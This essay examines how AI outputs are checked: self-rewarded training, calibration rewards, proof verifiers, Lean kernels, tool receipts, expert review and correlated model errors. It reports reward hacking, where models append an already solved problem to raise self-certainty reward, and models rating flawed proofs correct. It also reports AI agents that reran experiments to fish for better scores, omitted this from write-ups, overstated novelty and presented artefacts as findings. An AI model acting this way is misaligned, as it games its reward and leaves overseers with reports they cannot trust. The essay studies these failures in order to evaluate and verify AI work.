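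Sharpening explains why a model becomes surer of its existing answers, but not why it ends up giving one answer to every problem. Whether that happens seems to depend on the number of training problems. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on 128 problems or fewer, the model remained stable, but with 512 or more it learned to exploit the reward. The small number of problems may be why training on a short test such as AIME works.

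Ding offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect its answers to all problems in the same way, for example by favouring a certain number. With N problems, the adjustments specific to each problem receive only 1/N of the training, while a shared bias receives a push from all of them. The bias can grow as long as many answers are undecided. Adding problems makes each one take longer to settle, which gives the bias more time. In Ding's simplified model, collapse occurs above a critical number of problems:

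critical number ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

Here δ is the initial size of the shared bias, λ is how strongly it affects each answer, and G is a quantity that shrinks as the model's initial confidence grows. A model that starts out less confident should therefore collapse with fewer problems, and He and colleagues observed something similar. Ding also trained a small neural network and found that removing the shared bias prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's predictions of which networks would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

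Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse. Developers can stop training at the peak, which they can find by testing the model on a few problems with known answers. They can also train only on the easiest third of the problems, or use only fixed labels from the original model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports that training is steadier when the reward does not come from the model in its current state.

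Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for self-certainty. When the original model scored the responses throughout, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward while its accuracy fell. Training was stable when the scorer changed along with the model. The two findings are probably compatible, because a model can satisfy a fixed label only by matching it, but can learn to write whatever text a fixed scorer rates highly. The stability that Zhao and colleagues saw may also have depended on how long they trained, since He and colleagues saw self-certainty degrade as well.

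A model's own verdicts can support longer training when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues trained models on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own arithmetic, and its verdict was the reward. Its verdicts became less accurate at first as it learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. This training used 4,000 problems, far more than the number that caused collapse with majority labels. For questions without such an easy check, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that researchers still have no formal account of when a model's most common answer is a reliable label.

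### Rewarding accurate confidence

Known answers can be used to train a model's confidence as well as its answers. The usual reward encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its confidence after its answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

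| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

At 95%, for example, the average is 0.6 × 0.9975 − 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.2375. For an answer with any chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so overstating and understating confidence both lower the average reward. With accurate confidence, the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and giving it 0% confidence, since that earns 0.

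With some other penalties, a model could score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic penalty used in pre-training also favours accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, would score about −0.07 on average. A deliberately absurd answer stated at 0% would still score 0, which is higher.

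Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both paragraphs from many of them. With the usual reward, the model reached 63.0% accuracy, a calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so its stated confidence was useless for finding mistakes. The new reward lowered calibration error to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell only slightly, to 62.1%. Calibration was then excellent, but the stated confidence was still only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

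### Teaching a model to report its consistency

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to get the benefit of repeated answers from a single answer. Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 other questions. The number of correct answers determined the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

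Before collecting the evaluation data, Cacioli had registered a plan to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right. With this training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, results that required stopping under the plan's rules. The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by always giving its confidence as 95%.

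Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 5%. Answers given at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those given at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. A model trained on the same confidence levels assigned to questions at random had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching confidence to the questions. The result still needs replication because it comes from one training run on one model, added after the planned experiment had failed.

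Cacioli's experiment is another case of training confidence on checked answers. Cacioli describes the training targets as coming from the model's own sampled answers rather than an outside source of correct answers, but the method counts how many of those samples are right, which requires an answer key. When the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the method assigned 5% confidence, whereas a method based only on consistency would have assigned high confidence.

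### A verifier trained on graded proofs

Knowing the final answer helps little in judging a proof, because a model can reach the right result through bad reasoning. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a model that finds faults in proofs and scores them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample. The experts gave a complete proof 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

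A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while describing faults the proof didn't have. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a second verifier to judge whether the faults were real. Adding its judgement to the first verifier's reward raised the average quality score of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96. The second verifier assigned these scores, so they are less independent than an expert's would be.

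Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. At first the model often declared its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. To correct this, they had the model grade each proof it wrote, and based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof and correctly explained its faults could earn up to 0.24, while one that rated the same proof perfect earned nothing.

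As the proofs improved, grading them by hand became slower, so in the last two rounds of training the verifiers labelled new proofs without human graders. The first verifier examined each proof many times, and the second checked any faults it reported. If they found no real fault, the proof was labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement where they checked. However, if both verifiers consistently missed a fault, the flawed proof would still be labelled correct.

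The finished model wrote and checked its own proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 checks. Outside experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its complete solutions passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified real faults in its proofs. Training on graded work had therefore produced a self-check that was useful on very hard problems.

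### Trained perception and unfamiliar tasks

When this model grades its own proof, it consults nothing outside itself, so it is still checking itself. People have reason to rely on its verdicts because experts' grades shaped the model and experts later confirmed its results. Indian philosophers distinguish how validity arises from how anyone ascertains it. Training may have made the model's verdicts good, but people need a record of tested verdicts to know that it did.

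A model trained on checked answers resembles Kamalaśīla's jeweller, whose trained perception counts as valid by itself, while a model trained on its own most common answers is more like a dealer who never has a stone tested.

The comparison also raises the question of what happens when the jeweller meets an unfamiliar kind of stone. Several of the experiments tested trained models on tasks that were not part of their training. Yang and colleagues, who trained models to choose between solving a question and delegating it, did this in both directions between maths and science:

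| Training and measure | Similar tasks: before → after | Unfamiliar tasks: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: confidence, AUROC | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Cacioli, all questions: confidence, AUROC | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.62 |
| Yang and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model trained on maths, then tested on science: macro F1 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| The same model trained on science, then tested on maths: macro F1 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.51 → 0.78 |

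Every model did better than before on unfamiliar tasks, but the size of the improvement varied greatly. Training on science worked nearly as well for maths as training on maths (0.78 against 0.80), while training on maths helped much less with science. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the ability to rank answers carried over almost completely, but the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A developer could correct the confidence scores with checked answers from the new task. Without those answers, the scores would look as precise as before, but users could no longer interpret them in the same way.

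Yang and colleagues also checked whether their models had only learned which problems are hard for everyone. They tested models trained on maths or science on 722 programming problems. The models' choices tracked their own success rates better than they tracked an unrelated model's, so the models had learned something about their own abilities.

This kind of self-knowledge does not transfer well between models. Yang and colleagues used a policy trained for an 8-billion-parameter model to decide which maths questions a much smaller model should solve. The policy overestimated the smaller model's success rate by about 11 percentage points. Self-knowledge can also go out of date. One of their simpler training methods made a model worse at solving problems while teaching it to predict how well it had done before training. A self-check could also become inaccurate when a developer updates the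 model.

Vācaspati holds that the jeweller infers from past stones of the same type, and his account fits these results better than Kamalaśīla's. The woman would need a trained model's record on similar questions before relying on its 95% confidence in her eclipse date, not its record on maths or the record of an earlier version.

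## Checking by machine: proof checkers, program tests and tool records

A trained verifier may miss the same faults as the model it grades, because the two have usually learned from similar text. A program that applies fixed rules isn't trained on text, so it can't share the model's misconceptions, but it can check only what someone has put into a form it can process.

### How a proof checker works

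Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and their proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A very short one looks like this:

```
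theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The first line states that for any natural numbers a and b, twice a plus twice b equals twice their sum, which is why two even numbers add up to an even number. The second line proves this by taking a theorem from Lean's library, k × (m + n) = k × m + k × n, substituting 2, a and b for k, m and n, and swapping the two sides.

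A small program called the kernel works out what the second line proves and compares the result with the statement. The two match, so it accepts the proof. If the author had mistakenly ended the first line with 2 * (a * b), the cited theorem would still give a + b, and the kernel would reject the proof.

The author's confidence doesn't affect the check. An author could add a comment calling the result obvious or 99% certain, but Lean discards comments before the kernel runs. It also doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the second line, or whether they guessed it.

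In longer proofs, authors write short commands, and other parts of Lean expand them into full detail. Mistakes in that software do little harm, because the kernel checks the expanded proof. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) describe this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A reader still has to check that the author hasn't added assumptions or used the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap for now.

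A proof checker's verdict is informative mainly when it accepts a proof. Suppose it accepts one in a million of the false results that people submit and half of the true ones, rejecting the other half because their proofs have gaps. A result with a 1% chance of being true before the check then has a chance above 99.9% if the checker accepts it. A rejection only lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.5%. By contrast, when Gemma judged its own trivia answers, a "no" was much more informative than a "yes".

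### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Until recently, few results were written in a form Lean could check. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. According to Hales, Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took AI 11 days in 2026.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

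About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. The withdrawals are very weak evidence that the code protected the manuscripts that had it. All three go back to one error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a random error would more often than not have affected manuscripts without it. Lean's kernel will not accept a proof step with the wrong sign, which is a much better reason to trust the code.

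A manuscript can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

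A release in December 2026 has a similar gap. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture holds that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, so a single exception refutes it. OpenAI's model found one, and Lean accepted the proof. The six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many exceptions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accepted proof concerns only one, so readers have to rely on the papers for the broader results.

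### When the formal statement differs from the intended one

Even when the code includes the main theorem, it may state it wrongly. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a formal version that looks right but covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false and has no valid proof, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

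A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalising Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally added the condition that a is greater than c. Then aⁿ alone would be greater than cⁿ, and the proof would be trivial. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it wouldn't establish Fermat's theorem.

A successful proof is some evidence that the statement contains no error that would make it false, but it does not rule out errors that make it easier to prove. This matters most for statements too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and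 says the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, because the right group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad.

People who know in advance what they want proved can write the theorem statement themselves in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through Lean's kernel and checks that it proves the theorem in that file. According to Lean's reference manual, this check is meaningful only if the trusted file states the theorem correctly and the isolation is secure.

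The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean proof released alongside it, and finds that the two do not correspond. This does not undermine the theorem, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But someone who wants to learn why the theorem is true can't assume that Lean has checked the written explanation.

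Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will stop, which no algorithm can do. So no algorithm is guaranteed to translate every text faithfully, although a mathematician can still read a particular statement and see that the Lean version matches it.

### Guarantees with bounds

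People can also use a proof checker to show that software is free of a certain kind of fault, once they have fixed any such faults. Even then, the guarantee may hold only within certain bounds.

Suppose a proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each part of that guarantee leaves something open:

| Part of the guarantee | What it does not cover |
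|---|---|
| test programs built from the library | other programs that use the library differently |
| single-threaded | programs in which several processes run at once and may interfere with each other |
| cannot crash with a memory error | wrong results, or crashes for other reasons |
| any input up to a set size | larger inputs |

Within its bounds, the guarantee is still far stronger than any set of tests could provide. Even if the limit were only 16 bytes, the proof would cover all of the about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of that length.

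### What passing a test shows

A program test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a program looks for the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and switching to each larger number it meets. It gives the right answer for any list that contains a positive number, such as 3, 7 and 5. For −5 and −2 it gives 0, which isn't in the list, and no number of tests on lists with positive numbers would reveal this error.

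Testing a program on random inputs helps, but it can easily miss rare errors. If a program is wrong on a share f of all inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and it takes about 3,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. Test results also predict how often the program will fail in use only if users supply the same kind of inputs as the tests, whereas an attacker will look for inputs that fail.

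Incomplete tests can make models look better than they are. In 2023, EvalPlus added 80 times as many test cases to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. According to Tang, many solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. This result doesn't show how often current models write wrong programs that pass, because both the models and the tests have changed since. The problem remains, especially when developers reward a model for passing tests, because an incorrect program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one.

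Tests also miss requirements that don't affect a program's output. Code that uses a forbidden library, for example, can pass every test of its output. In Tang's experiments with coding constraints, models met at least 99% of the conventional constraints. Excluding rules about styling web pages, they broke 8.3% of the constraints that went against their habits, mostly by using urllib, a Python library that the instructions prohibited.

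A proof can cover inputs that tests miss. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose model that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the model then proved the code correct for every possible input. People later found two bugs outside the verified code, one in the software that runs Lean programs and one in a component that the proofs did not cover. The proof was still right, but anyone using the whole program was exposed to both bugs.

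### Comparing an agent's report with its actions

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine or an e-mail program. If the woman asks an agent about the eclipse, it may report that it ran an astronomical program for Luxor and got 2 August 2027. She can't tell from this answer whether it ran the program, but a record of its tool use kept by other software can show whether it did.

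Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, built NabaOS, a system that draws on ideas from Nyāya. When the model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it and writes a receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and certain facts from the output, such as senders or prices. It also contains a signature computed with a secret key that the model never has, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a search that never happened.

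The model then writes its answer and labels each claim by its source. NabaOS checks each kind of claim differently:

| Source of the claim | Example | What NabaOS checks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (pratyakṣa) | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The receipt records three |
| Inference (anumāna) | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The emails behind the inference exist |
| Comparison (upamāna) | "Alice wrote more often than Bob" | The comparison is valid |
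| Testimony (śabda) | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise" | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence (abhāva) | "No emails matched" | The search returned nothing |
| None | A claim with no evidence from a tool | Nothing, so NabaOS flags it |

The labels are more informative than a simple "verified" because they show a user that Alice's worry is the model's own interpretation. However, the model writes the labels itself and sometimes omits them. Claude included them in about 92% of its answers, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, included them in about 85%. NabaOS treats an answer without labels as ungrounded, but it can still catch a wrong number by comparing the text with the receipts.

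Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error. NabaOS detected 94.2% of references to tools the agent had never used, 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Answers it marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time.

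These rates probably overstate how well NabaOS would do in ordinary use. To create a wrong count, for example, Basu changed "3 emails" to "5 emails" in an otherwise correct answer, and NabaOS specifically compares counts. Real agents also make errors outside the six prepared types, such as reporting the right three emails but misreading what they ask for. The 98.7% also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test, and nobody knows whether real agents make errors at a similar rate.

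NabaOS has more trouble checking agents that use tools outside its control, because it has no receipts for those tools. It can still fetch the web pages an agent cites, repeat the agent's calculations and look for inconsistent dates. Fetching the cited pages exposed 78.4% of invented web addresses.

The checks are also less demanding than the Nyāya categories they are named after. Gaṅgeśa would assess testimony by examining the speaker's knowledge and honesty, while NabaOS checks only whether the agent opened the page. It confirms that an inference's premises exist, but not that the conclusion follows from them. Even a claim labelled as perception is only as reliable as the tool, since a receipt can prove that a search returned three emails but not that the inbox contains only three.

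Basu makes a similar criticism of zero-knowledge proofs, which can show cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output. These proofs take minutes for each question, and they show only that the computation was done correctly, so the answer could still be false.

### Who checks the checker?

A proof checker is itself a program that may contain mistakes, so we can ask what confirms Lean, just as Kumārila asked what confirms each confirming cognition. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug that let Lean's kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. Lean's developers had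 a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug itself.

The usual safeguard is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people. Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker, though only in a version that was a week out of date. Nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's, and the proof exploited both. If two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. That calculation works for accidental mistakes, but not when an author, human or AI, looks for a proof that exploits the weaknesses of both checkers.

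A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied the kernel's method for that part, so separate programs are not always independent.

Paulson (2026) was more sceptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writing that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He compared storing detailed proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, and would rather make the kernel smaller. Some proof assistants assume only a few basic principles and derive the rest from them, so a mistake in the derived part cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction.

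Paulson makes a strong case for small kernels, but new evidence soon weakened his objection to independent checkers. Within days, a search with an AI specialised in cybersecurity found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. No accepted false theorem had exposed these bugs, but in each case a second checker would have rejected what Lean's kernel accepted.

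Developers can also prove that a checker is correct. Work on *Lean4Lean*, a project to verify a checker written in Lean, had already uncovered one bug of this kind. By October 2026, Lean came with four checkers besides its official kernel. Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner, had written a proof of consistency for one of them, con-leche. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November.

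The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, which looks like the circle that Alston described. This circularity is fairly harmless, because a bug in the kernel would matter only if it affected this particular proof, and anyone can run the proof through other checkers. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The software that compiles and runs con-leche could also contain mistakes. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, so that the two versions depend on different compilers.

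The regress therefore stops at a few small programs and some assumptions about mathematics and computers. Kumārila would ask why we should not stop earlier and accept the original proof. We have more reason to trust a kernel because it is small enough for experts to read, it has handled hundreds of thousands of other theorems, and people compete to break it. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison, included 36 checkers by December 2026. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject.

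Most people still have to take someone's word that the check was run. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider a theorem something he knows until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. This standard for knowledge is stricter than most people's and would exclude much of what mathematicians take from one another's papers. An appeal to Lean is also easier to test than most appeals to authority, because anyone with the code can repeat the check.

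Checking proofs by machine is getting harder as the proofs grow. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another proof already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current way of running independent checkers does not work at that size.

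## Checking by people, other models and events

Proof checkers and test suites can't determine whether a research paper answers a worthwhile question or whether a chart shows what it is meant to show. To check such work, someone has to ask a person or another model, or wait and see what happens.

### People who know the work

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the tasks come from regular work there, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements that its work meets, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round tested six models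 on 11 tasks. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a round with newer models. None of the six produced work that Epoch would accept from an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Having a model grade its own work instead would be cheaper but risky. It might rate its own output above better human work, or be unable to recognise why the human work is better. Then the weakness that caused the flaws in its work would also make its review unreliable.

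Hong and colleagues describe a fault from the October round that a program would probably not have caught. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was accurate, so a program that recalculated it would have confirmed it. A checker has to know how such experiments go wrong to see that the figure reflected the output limit rather than the models' abilities.

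This kind of checking takes a lot of work because a person has to evaluate and correct each piece. Epoch has dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates the making of these charts.

The Remote Labor Index uses a simpler standard, comparing an AI's work on a real freelance project with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that evaluators found Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best AI when the index began. Faults are easier to see next to the professional's version, but someone who needs a job done for the first time doesn't have one.

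### What a write-up leaves out

Reading only a model's account of its work can mislead even an expert. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training.

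Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of a model in training. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new.

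Owen and Bye consider the write-ups misleading but not directly untrue, so a reader could have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. The transcripts of the models' work showed what had happened, which is a good reason to keep such records, much as NabaOS keeps receipts for an agent's tool use.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write its own paper. An unusually well-qualified grader, one of the researchers who wrote the original paper, then reviewed the result. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

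The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their best ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found them useless and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The results may differ because Owen and Bye asked agents for a higher score, which reruns can inflate, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a publishable paper.

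### How far to trust an expert's verdict

The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, but they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that the project's leaders are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself. They recruited collaborators with other views to limit that position's effect on their work. Biases like these probably made little difference to scores of 1 and 2, but they could change the result in a closer case.

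Blind review avoids some of these biases but is very noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances, which exploits luck just as repeating a training run does.

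### Explanations that convince

Most people who check a model's answer know less than these reviewers and rely on the explanation that comes with it. Zhu and colleagues measure how much explanations help by sorting answers into four groups. The groups depend on whether the answer is right and whether a reader who sees only the answer judges it correctly. Readers then see the explanation as well, and the score is the average of four shares:

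score = ¼ × (share judged correctly among right answers accepted without an explanation + the same share for right answers rejected + for wrong answers rejected + for wrong answers accepted)

If the shares are 95%, 80%, 75% and 30%, the score is 70%. The 30% is for wrong answers that looked right from the start, where a reader most needs help.

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because readers found it harder to recognise a stronger model's wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions. The score accounts for difficulty only roughly, since it records whether a reader misjudged the bare answer but not how hard that answer was to judge.

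Zhu and colleagues found that hedging did not reliably help readers, and their method shows why. They ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured by token probabilities, stated confidence or P(True). They then rewrote the explanations for the lowest-ranked answers to sound uncertain, varying the share rewritten from none to all.

In most cases, the best choice was to hedge all of the answers or none, and the score usually rose by less than 2 points. Hedging only some would have worked best if low confidence had picked out the mistakes, but the confidence measures did not separate wrong answers from right ones well enough, so readers saw hedges on both.

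The fact-check that did help readers came from another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the individual claims in smaller models' explanations, and a rewriting step flagged the doubtful ones. Scores on factual questions rose by 2.6 to 8.6 points. The readers were again models, so the effect on people is less certain.

### Asking another model the same question

The simplest way to use a second model as a check is to ask it the same question and compare the answers. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct when the two models often make the same mistakes.

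Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

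These figures cover only questions that both models get wrong, so the number of such questions matters too. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly:

| How the models' mistakes are related | Both right | Both give the same wrong answer | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 640 | 13 | 98% |
| They fail on unrelated questions, but when both fail they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 640 | 24 | 96% |
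| The second model fails on half of the first one's mistakes, and then chooses the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 700 | 60 | 92% |
| Identical | 800 | 200 | 80% |

When the models share half of their mistakes, agreement is still good evidence, but about 8% of the agreed answers are wrong. That is four times the rate expected if the mistakes were unrelated.

Overlap in models' mistakes also distorts grading. If a developer uses one model's answers to mark another's, a mistake that both make counts as a right answer. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. The judges underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

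### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use a model as a judge, asking it which of two responses is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested such judges on 400 pairs with trusted verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91 to 93% of the pairs. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

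If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, each is wrong on about 60% of the pairs that the other gets wrong. If their errors were unrelated, fewer than 1% of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong. With this correlation, about 5% are wrong, compared with 8% for one judge alone.

Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation r into an effective number of independent judges:

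effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

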